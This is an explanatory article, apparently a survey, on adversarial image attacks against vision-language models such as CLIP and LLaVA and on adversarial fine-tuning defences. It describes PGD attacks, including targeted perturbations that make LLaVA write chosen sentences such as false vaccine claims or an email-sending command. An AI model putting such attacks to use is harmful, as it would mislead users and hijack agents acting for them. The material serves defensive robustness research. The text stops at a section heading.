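# Defending vision-language models against adversarial images: adversarial fine-tuning, consistency methods and their limits

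## How a small change to an image misleads a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that relates images to text. Some VLMs match pictures with captions. Others, known as generative VLMs, write a reply to a picture and an accompanying question or instruction. Researchers also call generative VLMs large vision-language models (LVLMs) or multi-modal large language models (MLLMs).

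Both kinds share a weakness with other neural networks. An attacker can make the model misreport what an image shows by changing its pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and can often make a generative VLM write a sentence chosen in advance. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Most defences belong to one of two families. Adversarial fine-tuning further trains a finished model on images that an attack alters during the training. Consistency methods require the model to treat different versions of an image alike, either during training or when someone uses it.

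The person harmed may be an ordinary user with no part in the attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) considers a third party who publishes an altered image that a user later asks a model about. The model's reply might send the user to a malicious website or repeat false information. The image looks normal and the model is generally reliable on other images, so the user has little reason to be suspicious.

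### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Much of the work on this problem concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two neural networks, called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so one can compare an image directly with a sentence.

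The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP trains on batches of N images and their N captions. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 true pairs, so each batch also supplied about a billion false ones.

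A model trained this way can classify images into categories for which it has had no specific training, a use known as zero-shot classification. One writes a short text for each of K candidate classes, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and passes these texts through the text encoder. If φ(x) is the embedding of image x and ψ(tₖ) the embedding of the text for class k, the prediction is

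predicted class = the k with the largest cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

With this method, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. That matched ResNet-50, an established image classifier, although CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 was trained on. Once the class names are chosen, the text embeddings stay fixed and only φ(x) depends on the picture, so an attacker who can move φ(x) can change the answer.

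### How generative models use CLIP's image encoder

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, the two generative VLMs that appear most often in this research, both use CLIP to encode the image. They differ in how they pass the encoding to a language model.

LLaVA, introduced by Liu, Li and colleagues in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces for each patch of an image. A trained matrix W converts these vectors Z into vectors H = W · Z, which have the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes them as it would process words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes them as prefix tokens, word-like inputs placed before the text. The later LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and accepts larger images, of 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

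OpenFlamingo (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023), an open reproduction of Google DeepMind's Flamingo, leaves the text sequence unchanged and adds cross-attention layers to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. A trained module condenses CLIP's patch features, and in the added layers each position in the text draws on the image features most relevant to it. The 9-billion-parameter version has one cross-attention layer for every four layers of the language model.

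From there on the two designs work alike. The language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole reply y to image x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

Every factor depends on the image x, which reaches the language model only through the image encoder. Both systems use CLIP's encoder unchanged, so they share its weaknesses.

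### The perturbation budget

Researchers usually quantify "changes too small to notice" with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most an attacker may change any single pixel value. A standard digital image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers give ε as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 4/255, each value can rise or fall by at most four levels, about 1.6% of the full range.

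An attacked image z of an original x must be a valid image and satisfy |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. The attack on a classifier succeeds if the model predicts the wrong class for z.

Even when the change to each value is limited, the attacker may alter every value in the image at once. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue.

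The budget is only a rough proxy for human perception. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) judged changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible in *Robust CLIP*, but said a user looking closely might notice changes of 4/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted this kind of limit as a natural starting point in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later research.

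### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a model scores an image as

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker adds a small change δᵢ to each value, which shifts the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Each product is largest when δᵢ uses the whole budget and has the same sign as wᵢ, in which case it equals ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore

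ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the weights have average size m, the total shift is ε · m · n. It grows with the number of values n, even though the limit ε on the change to each value stays the same. At ε = 4/255 and n = 150,528, ε · n is about 2,361, so even very small weights can produce a large shift.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and its expected effect is zero. If all the weights have the same size m, a typical random pattern of +ε and −ε moves the score by about ε · m · √n. For an image with n = 150,528 values, the adversarial pattern moves it nearly 390 times as far. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs and still fail on an adversarial image with less visible noise.

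An invented example shows how this affects CLIP. It has two classes, cat and dog, and its embeddings have two dimensions, while real ones have hundreds. The text for "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and the text for "dog" has (0.8, 0.6). The attack moves the embedding of a cat photograph from (0.96, 0.28) to (0.936, 0.352). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two of them is the sum of the products of their coordinates.

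| Image | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.936 | cat |
| Attacked | 0.936 | 0.960 | dog |

The ranking flipped even though the embedding hardly moved, because classification depends only on which similarity is larger. The lead of "cat" over "dog" went from +0.024 to −0.024, a change of 0.048. If that lead depended linearly on the pixels, as described above, an average weight of about 0.00002 per pixel value would be enough to produce this change within a budget of 4/255.

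Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a truly linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 of the pixel range, far more than 4/255, but images of handwritten digits have only a few hundred values across which the changes can add up.

Deep networks are not linear, so the argument does not fit them exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined real networks along the line from an image to its attacked version. The two images lay in different linear regions, which are regions where the network's output is a linear function of its input. A strictly linear account would place them in the same region. The slope of the output also changed more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The weighted sum is best treated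 as an explanation of why high-dimensional inputs give an attacker so much room to change the output, and finding a good perturbation for a deep network takes a search.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which a small change would alter some chosen quantity. Training a network uses gradients to adjust the weights. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The quantity it tries to increase is a loss L, a number that is high when the model's output is wrong. The procedure runs as follows:

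1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move every value by a small fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
5. Wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection. Clip any value that has left the valid range of an image.
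6. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula, in which Π stands for the projection and y for the correct answer:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is four levels and each step is one level. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first four steps raise the value to 124. The fifth would take it to 125, but the projection returns it to 124. Later steps can still lower the value if changes elsewhere in the picture reverse the gradient. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single large step, so it cannot make such corrections.

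PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To test whether it misses much, Mądry and colleagues ran it on small image classifiers, restarting from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at distinct perturbations with very similar losses, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD in a training method in which the model minimises the loss that the attack maximises. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Many of the experiments on VLMs use a variant, APGD (Auto-PGD), which sets its own step size, so the experimenter chooses only the number of steps.

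### What attackers aim for and what they know

An untargeted attack aims at any wrong answer. Against CLIP it raises the loss on the correct class. Against a generative VLM it makes a correct caption or answer y as improbable as possible, by maximising

−[ log p(y₁ | x + δ) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x + δ) + … ]

over all perturbations δ within the budget. A targeted attack aims at one particular output. The attacker puts the desired sentence in place of y and minimises the same expression, which makes that sentence as probable as possible.

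Targeted attacks are harder because the model must produce a long sentence word for word. Schlarmann and Hein measured the difference on OpenFlamingo with a budget of 1/255. After 10 steps of APGD, the untargeted attack had cut the model's caption score from about 84 on unaltered images to 38.6, while the targeted attack had not succeeded on any image. The targeted attack worked on 12% of images at 100 steps, 56% at 500 and 83% at 5,000. An experimenter who stopped at 10 steps would have wrongly concluded that targeted attacks don't work on this model.

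All of this assumes a white-box attacker, one who has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Anyone can do this with an openly published model. If a model has a defence, it also matters a lot whether the attacker knows about it, but the models in this section have none. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, which means crafting the image on a different, available model in the hope that it also misleads the target.

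### How researchers score the damage

The two basic measures for classification are clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, the share of correct answers after an attack that stays within a stated limit on how much the image may change. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

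An image has no single correct caption, so researchers compare a model's captions with ones that people wrote. The usual measure is CIDEr, which counts the word sequences that a generated caption shares with the human ones and gives more weight to distinctive sequences. The lowest possible score is 0, and good models exceed 100. When Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human captions at random, the average score was about 3, so a model that scores 3 does no better than captions written for other pictures.

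Visual question answering (VQA) accuracy compares the model's short answer to a question about an image with a set of answers that people gave. The natural measure for targeted attacks is the success rate, the share of images for which the output contains the attacker's exact sentence.

### What happens to models without a defence

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP and both generative models in the white-box setting. They used the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use. Its clean accuracy, averaged over 13 zero-shot datasets ranging from cars and flowers to satellite photographs, was 73.1%, and its robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 was 0.0%. In the table, COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with captions, and VQAv2 is a collection of questions about images.

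| Undefended model | Measure | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Average zero-shot accuracy (%) | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | VQAv2 (VQA accuracy, %) | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | COCO captions (CIDEr) | 79.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | VQAv2 (VQA accuracy, %) | 48.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

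The caption scores are at or near those of shuffled captions. The captions are often fluent, which makes the errors harder to catch. In earlier experiments by Schlarmann and Hein, changing each pixel value by at most one level made OpenFlamingo describe a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

CLIP can be misled by smaller image changes and by attacks that need less computation. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports results for a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, under ten steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 0.7% on a dataset of food photographs and from 87.4% to 1.0% on pet breeds. Of the nine datasets tested, accuracy under attack was highest on a collection of common objects, where it fell from 85.7% to 14.7%.

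The targeted results are more troubling for anyone who relies on a model's description. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences that an attacker might want a model to write, including a warning to sell one's stocks, a false claim about vaccines with a link attached, and a command that would make a model with access to email send a message. They tried each on 25 images. At 2/255, 10,000 steps of APGD per image made LLaVA-1.5 write the chosen sentence every time. That is a modest amount of computation for an attacker who needs only one picture that will reach many people. With 500 steps, the average success rate was 59.3% at 2/255 and 100% at 4/255.

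More recent tests on LLaVA-1.5 gave similar results. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) used 336 × 336 pixel images and perturbation budgets up to 8/255. Under the strongest attack, the undefended model's average caption score fell from 100.3 to 1.1 and its average VQA accuracy from 54.6% to zero, and targeted attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

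Keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection, because images crafted against one model can also mislead another. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on images crafted against OpenFlamingo at 4/255, its COCO score dropped from 115.5 to 25.5. Images crafted against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. The two systems have different language models and connecting parts but share an image encoder, where most of the damage probably occurs. The researchers infer that closed models are at risk too. This follows most directly for closed models built on the same public encoder, and the experiment did not test a closed model with its own encoder. They also cite earlier attacks on Google's Bard, a commercial system, which succeeded with large perturbations.

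## Adversarial fine-tuning guided by class names and captions

A direct defence against adversarial images is to train the model on them, with the right answers attached. Adversarial training does this by running the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over z of L(θ; z, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct answer and z for any version of the training image x within the perturbation budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to find weights that keep the loss low even on the worst image the attack can find. In adversarial fine-tuning, one training step runs as follows:

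1. Take a batch of images and their labels.
2. Run a few rounds of PGD on each image.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Discard the attacked images. The encoder has changed, so the attack must start again when the same picture next comes up.

Each round of PGD needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so a training step with ten rounds takes about eleven times as much compute as an ordinary one. Even so, Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that two epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet with a ten-round attack take only about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

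Researchers test the fine-tuned model with stronger attacks than those used in training. Several of the tests below use AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines APGD with other attacks and requires no tuning.

### TeCoA: training on class names

An ordinary classifier faces the same classes in training and in use, but people use CLIP on classes that were unknown during fine-tuning. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an imbalance of knowledge, because the attacker knows the task's classes and the defender must train without knowing them. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between image and text embeddings.

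Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed a loss that keeps the text in play. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), leaves the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder φ on

L(z, y) = −log [ exp( cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y)) / τ ) / Σₖ exp( cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)) / τ ) ]

The sum runs over the texts tₖ for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and t_y is the text for the correct one. The temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity, though some papers leave it out of the formula. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct class. In the earlier cat photograph example, with τ = 0.01, the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 92% to 8% and raises the loss from 0.09 to 2.49. The weight update then moves the attacked picture's embedding back towards the text for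 "cat" and away from the text for "dog".

Fine-tuning on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255 raised the robust accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which learns a small addition to the model's input without changing its weights. Prompt tuning worked better than fine-tuning without text guidance, but worse with it.

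### Where TeCoA falls short

TeCoA's gain in robustness came with a large loss of clean accuracy, which varied widely between datasets. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, trained TeCoA on ImageNet with ViT-B/32 and a budget of 2/255. Average robust accuracy over 16 datasets rose from 0.4% to 26.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 65.6% to 49.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 61.9% to 55.7% on ImageNet, but from 83.5% to 41.8% on food photographs and from 58.6% to 25.3% on car models.

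Schlarmann and colleagues attribute this to the fixed list of class texts. The loss depends only on an image's similarity to those 1,000 texts. If ImageNet's class names don't distinguish two models of car, the loss does not penalise an encoder that represents them identically.

The training attack has the same narrow focus. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, ran it on 10,000 ImageNet images. The images' average similarity to their class names fell from 0.285 to 0.120, while their similarity to detailed captions fell less, from 0.313 to 0.203. Training an encoder on such images does less to protect its representation of whatever else they show.

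Cosine similarity causes a separate weakness because it ignores the length of a vector. The embeddings (0.96, 0.28) and (1.92, 0.56) have the same similarity to every text, so fine-tuning can change an embedding's length without affecting the loss. Generative VLMs, however, use image features at their full length, and their language models were trained on the original features. Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the part that connects image and language would fix the length, but they see no easy remedy for the distorted classes.

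They measured the combined damage by training ViT-L/14 encoders with TeCoA on ImageNet and putting them into LLaVA-1.5 7B. The caption score on unaltered COCO images fell from 115.5 to 98.4 with a training budget of 2/255, and to 88.3 with 4/255. Under attack at 2/255, the score rose from 4.0 to 44.2 with the 2/255 encoder and to 50.9 with the 4/255 encoder. With the 4/255 encoder, LLaVA described an unaltered picture of a busy city street as a large group of people standing in a parking lot.

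### Text-guided attention

TGA-ZSR (Yu et al., 2024) extends TeCoA's loss with terms based on text-guided attention, a map of which parts of an image are relevant to a given text. These terms keep the fine-tuned model's maps close to those of the original CLIP, so that an attack cannot easily shift the model's focus to the background.

Zhang and colleagues compared TGA-ZSR with TeCoA by training ViT-B/32 at 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. Average clean accuracy over 15 other datasets was 54.6% for TGA-ZSR and 43.1% for TeCoA. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.9% for TGA-ZSR and 23.6% for TeCoA.

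Results at larger budgets conflict. Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 4/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 18.7% for TGA-ZSR and 14.0% for TeCoA. Waseda and colleagues used the same data and budget with ViT-B/16, a CLIP model that uses smaller image patches, and got 10.3% for TGA-ZSR and 21.8% for TeCoA. Their TGA-ZSR model scored 83.4% on clean ImageNet images, 20 points above their TeCoA model, so it had probably fitted the ImageNet labels at the expense of robustness. The ranking of the two methods evidently depends on training details that have little to do with the idea behind either.

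### Detailed captions

If class names are too narrow, one remedy is to use text that describes the whole picture. Waseda and colleagues had a generative VLM, InternVL-2.5-8B, describe every ImageNet training image in up to 50 words, about as much as CLIP's text encoder can take. Their method, QT-AFT, uses the loss

L(z) = ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² − λ · log [ probability of the right caption among those in the batch ]

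where φ₀ is the original encoder and λ is 10. The first term is that of FARE, a method without text that holds the attacked image's embedding near the original one. It compares vectors at full length, so it also removes the freedom that cosine similarity leaves. The attack raises the whole sum, which drives the picture away from its original embedding and from its caption at once.

Trained on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 51.6% clean accuracy and 25.8% accuracy under AutoAttack over 16 other datasets. FARE reached 50.3% and 22.4%, and TeCoA 43.3% and 21.8%. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA was more robust, scoring 32.8% under attack compared with 19.6% for QT-AFT.

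To isolate the effect of the captions, Waseda and colleagues replaced them with class names and kept the rest of the loss unchanged. Robust accuracy dropped to 23.3% and clean accuracy to 49.7%, so the captions added about two points to each in this setting. It is less clear which parts of the captions help. When they deleted only the adjectives and adverbs, robust accuracy dropped to 24.3%, which they take as a sign that descriptive words matter. But when they kept only the nouns, which also removed the adjectives and adverbs, it was 25.6%. The two results are hard to reconcile, and with 1,000 test images per dataset, differences of about a point may mean little.

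QT-AFT's gain in robustness did not hold up in the larger ViT-L/14, again with ImageNet and 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 57.2%, against 54.5% for FARE, but its average accuracy under attack was 24.7%, slightly below FARE's 25.5%. FARE's lead under attack depends on one dataset, PCAM, which consists of microscope images of tissue with two possible answers. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by 0.8 points. On PCAM, QT-AFT scored 60.7% on clean images and 28.4% under attack, while FARE scored 48.0% on both, which is what a model would score by giving every image the same answer. Attacks can't lower the score of such a model, and this raises its average under attack.

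### Attacks against several descriptions

Zhang and colleagues still used class labels for supervision but changed the text that the training attack pushes images away from. They had noticed that images altered to be less similar to "a photo of a" followed by the class name often remained similar to fuller descriptions of the class. In a test on six kinds of animal, the attack made every image less similar to the standard phrase, but made only 64.8% less similar to descriptions from a language model.

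Their method, SAFT, asks a language model what each class looks like and keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name, which filters out invented details. The attack then lowers the average similarity to all five:

minimise over δ: (1/5) · [ cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t₁)) + … + cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t₅)) ]

SAFT's weight update builds on TGA-ZSR's loss, so TGA-ZSR is the natural comparison. With ViT-B/32, Tiny-ImageNet and a perturbation limit of 1/255, SAFT raised average accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 31.5% to 35.4%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, accuracy rose only from 28.9% to 30.1%, so most of the gain under PGD disappeared. Clean accuracy rose from 54.6% to 55.3%. Training took about 40% longer and used nearly twice the memory.

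Zhang and colleagues also report a ten-point lead over FARE with ViT-L/14 in the same training setting. That figure is doubtful because SAFT's accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy to the second decimal place on three of the datasets, which suggests a failed attack or a copying error.

### Class hierarchies

ImageNet's classes form a tree in which a wolf is a canine, a canine is a carnivore and a carnivore is a mammal. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), Dong, Zhang and colleagues attacked fine-tuned encoders with images crafted to hide these broader categories. Encoders trained on the narrow classes resisted the attacks poorly, and the images often made the model misidentify the narrow class too.

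Their method therefore computes a loss at every level of the tree, up to five levels above the narrow class. It looks for a single perturbation that raises the weighted sum of these losses, with weights that fall from 1 for the narrow class to 1/6 at the top. No single picture represents a broad category such as carnivores, so at the higher levels the method compares the category's name with the average embedding of its members in the batch. It also slightly perturbs the text embeddings and trains the last layer of the text encoder.

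The embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, where the available space grows exponentially towards the edge. A tree fits into it with little distortion, with general categories near the centre and specific ones near the edge. Dong and colleagues prove that the margin between classes can grow without limit near the edge, and argue that attacks that must overcome margins of many sizes produce more general training examples.

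They trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and averaged accuracy over 15 datasets, including ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, their method reached 62.1% accuracy on clean images and 42.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.6% and 37.6% for TeCoA. The advantage was smaller when they trained and tested at 4/255, where their method reached 38.8% on clean images and 14.7% under attack, compared with 37.7% and 13.0% for TeCoA.

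Another experiment at 1/255 separates the effect of the extra category names from that of the geometry. Adding the broader categories in ordinary Euclidean space mainly improved robust accuracy on those categories, from 47.2% to 55.4%, while accuracy on the narrow classes rose only from 37.6% to 38.2%. The larger improvement on narrow classes appeared only with the full hyperbolic method. The broader categories did help within that method, where accuracy was 40.2% with an attack on the narrow classes alone and 42.7% with an attack on all levels.

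### Using the text encoder's responses

All these methods depend on particular texts. Cui and colleagues try to protect meanings that the training texts don't cover. They start from the drift Δ, which is the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the attacked image minus the original encoder's embedding of the clean one, with both scaled to length 1. For a text with embedding s, also of length 1, drift changes the image's similarity to that text by s · Δ. Drift can change an answer if it lies along a direction that separates two meanings, but is harmless if it is at right angles to every meaningful text.

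Their method, TRAG, estimates which directions carry meaning by probing the text encoder. It takes the 1,000 ImageNet class names and calculates how each text's embedding would respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent its words. Directions in which the embedding moves a lot receive a heavy penalty, and directions in which it hardly moves receive a light one. For each training image, TRAG averages these penalties over the class names, with more weight on names that the original CLIP considers a good match. The result is a matrix M, and the training loss becomes

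L = L(TeCoA) + λ · Δᵀ M Δ

with λ set to 15. In two dimensions, M might weight one direction by 1.6 and the other by 0.4. A drift of 0.1 then costs 0.016 along the first and 0.004 along the second. A penalty that ignored meaning would charge 0.010 for either.

### How much the text itself contributes

Cui and colleagues also tested most of these methods in one setting: ViT-B/32, ImageNet, a perturbation budget of 2/255 in training and testing, and two forms of APGD with 20 steps each. AGFT, which trains the model to match the original CLIP's predictions, was the strongest earlier method under attack, averaged over 16 datasets.

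| Method | Guidance during training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 65.6 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | class names | 49.2 | 26.3 |
| TGA-ZSR | class names, attention maps | 52.6 | 29.3 |
| FARE | original embeddings, no text | 57.1 | 29.3 |
| QT-AFT | original embeddings, captions | 56.1 | 29.9 |
| AGFT | original predictions | 56.4 | 33.6 |
| TRAG | class names, text-weighted drift penalty | 59.6 | 35.1 |

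TRAG's lead comes partly from ImageNet, which is both the training set and one of the 16 datasets. TRAG's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 71.2%, compared with 61.9% for the original CLIP. On the other 15 datasets, TRAG leads AGFT by 1.0 point under attack and FARE by 1.7 points on clean images.

Captions seem to help less here than in the tests by Waseda and colleagues. QT-AFT is FARE with captions added, and they raised robust accuracy by half a point but lowered clean accuracy by a point. With ViT-L/14 in an otherwise identical setting, they raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points.

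TRAG's own gains also depend little on the details of the text. Cui and colleagues replaced its penalty with one that treats all directions alike and still got 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy. When they kept the text-based penalties but assigned them to the wrong class names, they got 58.8% and 34.8%. Correct guidance from the text encoder therefore adds less than a point to either figure, while TRAG beats TeCoA by about ten points on clean images and nine under attack. Most of that advantage seems to come from combining class labels with any penalty for moving away from the original embedding, although the TeCoA model also had a different training schedule.

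Richer text seems to improve robustness, but only slightly. In the experiments that changed only the text, robust accuracy under AutoAttack or APGD changed by at most about 2.5 points, and often by less than one. Clean accuracy has recovered much more since TeCoA, but more because methods keep the encoder close to its original state than because of richer text. FARE does this without any text.

The pattern is similar when the encoders are used in a generative model. Cui and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet with an attack budget of 2/255, put them into LLaVA-1.5 7B and attacked the whole model with the same budget. Under their strongest attack on COCO captions, TeCoA scored 40.4 and TGA-ZSR 42.1, while FARE scored 70.1, QT-AFT 71.3 and TRAG 73.5. TRAG's penalty, like TeCoA's loss, does not depend on the embedding's length, yet LLaVA scored 116.2 on clean images with TRAG and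 101.9 with TeCoA. Letting the embedding's length change may therefore harm generative models less than changing its direction.

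## Fine-tuning that keeps the encoder's original embeddings

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), the text-free method in the comparisons above, to avoid the damage that TeCoA does to generative VLMs. The goal was to make the encoder robust while keeping its embeddings close to the original ones, so that the new encoder can replace the old one without changing anything else.

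### FARE's loss

For a training image x, FARE's loss is

L(φ, x) = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, φ is the copy being trained, and z is any version of the image x within the perturbation budget. PGD perturbs the image to push φ(z) as far as possible from φ₀(x), and the weight update then reduces that distance. The training needs no labels or captions, so any collection of images would do.

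This one term covers both robustness and compatibility. The allowed perturbations include no change at all, so the loss also limits how far the clean image's embedding can move. If the largest distance is d, the clean and attacked embeddings both lie within d of φ₀(x), so they are within 2d of each other. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the true value may be somewhat larger than the loss measured in training.

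### A bound on the change in similarity

CLIP classifies by cosine similarity, while FARE limits a distance. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. For every text t,

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min( 2/‖φ₀(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖

The proof starts by scaling all the embeddings to length 1. The change in similarity is then the dot product of the text vector with the difference between the two image vectors, so it cannot exceed the length of that difference. Let d be the distance between the unscaled image embeddings. Dividing both by ‖φ₀(x)‖ leaves them d/‖φ₀(x)‖ apart. The new embedding may still not have length 1, and correcting this moves it by at most another d/‖φ₀(x)‖, because the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them. The scaled image embeddings are therefore at most 2d/‖φ₀(x)‖ apart. Swapping the roles of the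 two embeddings gives the other term in the minimum.

Suppose an image's original and fine-tuned embeddings both have length 10 and are 0.5 apart. The image's similarity to any text can then change by at most 2/10 × 0.5 = 0.1. The proof works for any two vectors, so the same limit applies to an attacked image whose embedding is 0.5 away from the clean image's original embedding.

A limit of 0.1 does not guarantee the same prediction, because the similarities to two classes could move by 0.1 in opposite directions, and "cat" led "dog" by only 0.024 in the earlier example. Real drift is also much larger than 0.5. Schlarmann and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images, using encoders they had trained with a budget of 4/255. On clean images, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 47.6 for FARE (a typical distance of about 6.9) and 292.7 for TeCoA. With embeddings of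 length 10, a drift of 6.9 would allow the similarity to change by 1.38, which hardly constrains it. The theorem gives a good reason to minimise this distance, but experiments are needed to show how much of CLIP's behaviour survives.

The same measurements do show that the training works as intended. Under attack at 4/255, the average squared distance was 903.8 for the original CLIP, 335.0 for TeCoA and 81.9 for FARE.

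The theorem also doesn't directly cover generative models. FARE's loss compares a single vector per image, the class token, which summarises the whole picture. LLaVA instead uses the vectors for individual patches, from the encoder's second-to-last layer. The evidence that these patch vectors stay usable is therefore experimental. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the vectors in the loss, but this needed more memory and brought no improvement.

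### Training and cost

Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet for two epochs without labels. They chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. The attack took ten PGD steps of 1/255 each, with a budget of 2/255 or 4/255.

Their estimate that fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP matches a rough calculation. Fine-tuning goes through 1.28 million images twice, with about eleven times the usual computation per image, which is equivalent to ordinary training on roughly 28 million images. CLIP's original training went through 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion in total.

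Keeping the encoder close to the original can limit its robustness. In trials with the smaller ViT-B/32, a learning rate ten times higher raised robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered average clean accuracy on other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate.

### Results against TeCoA

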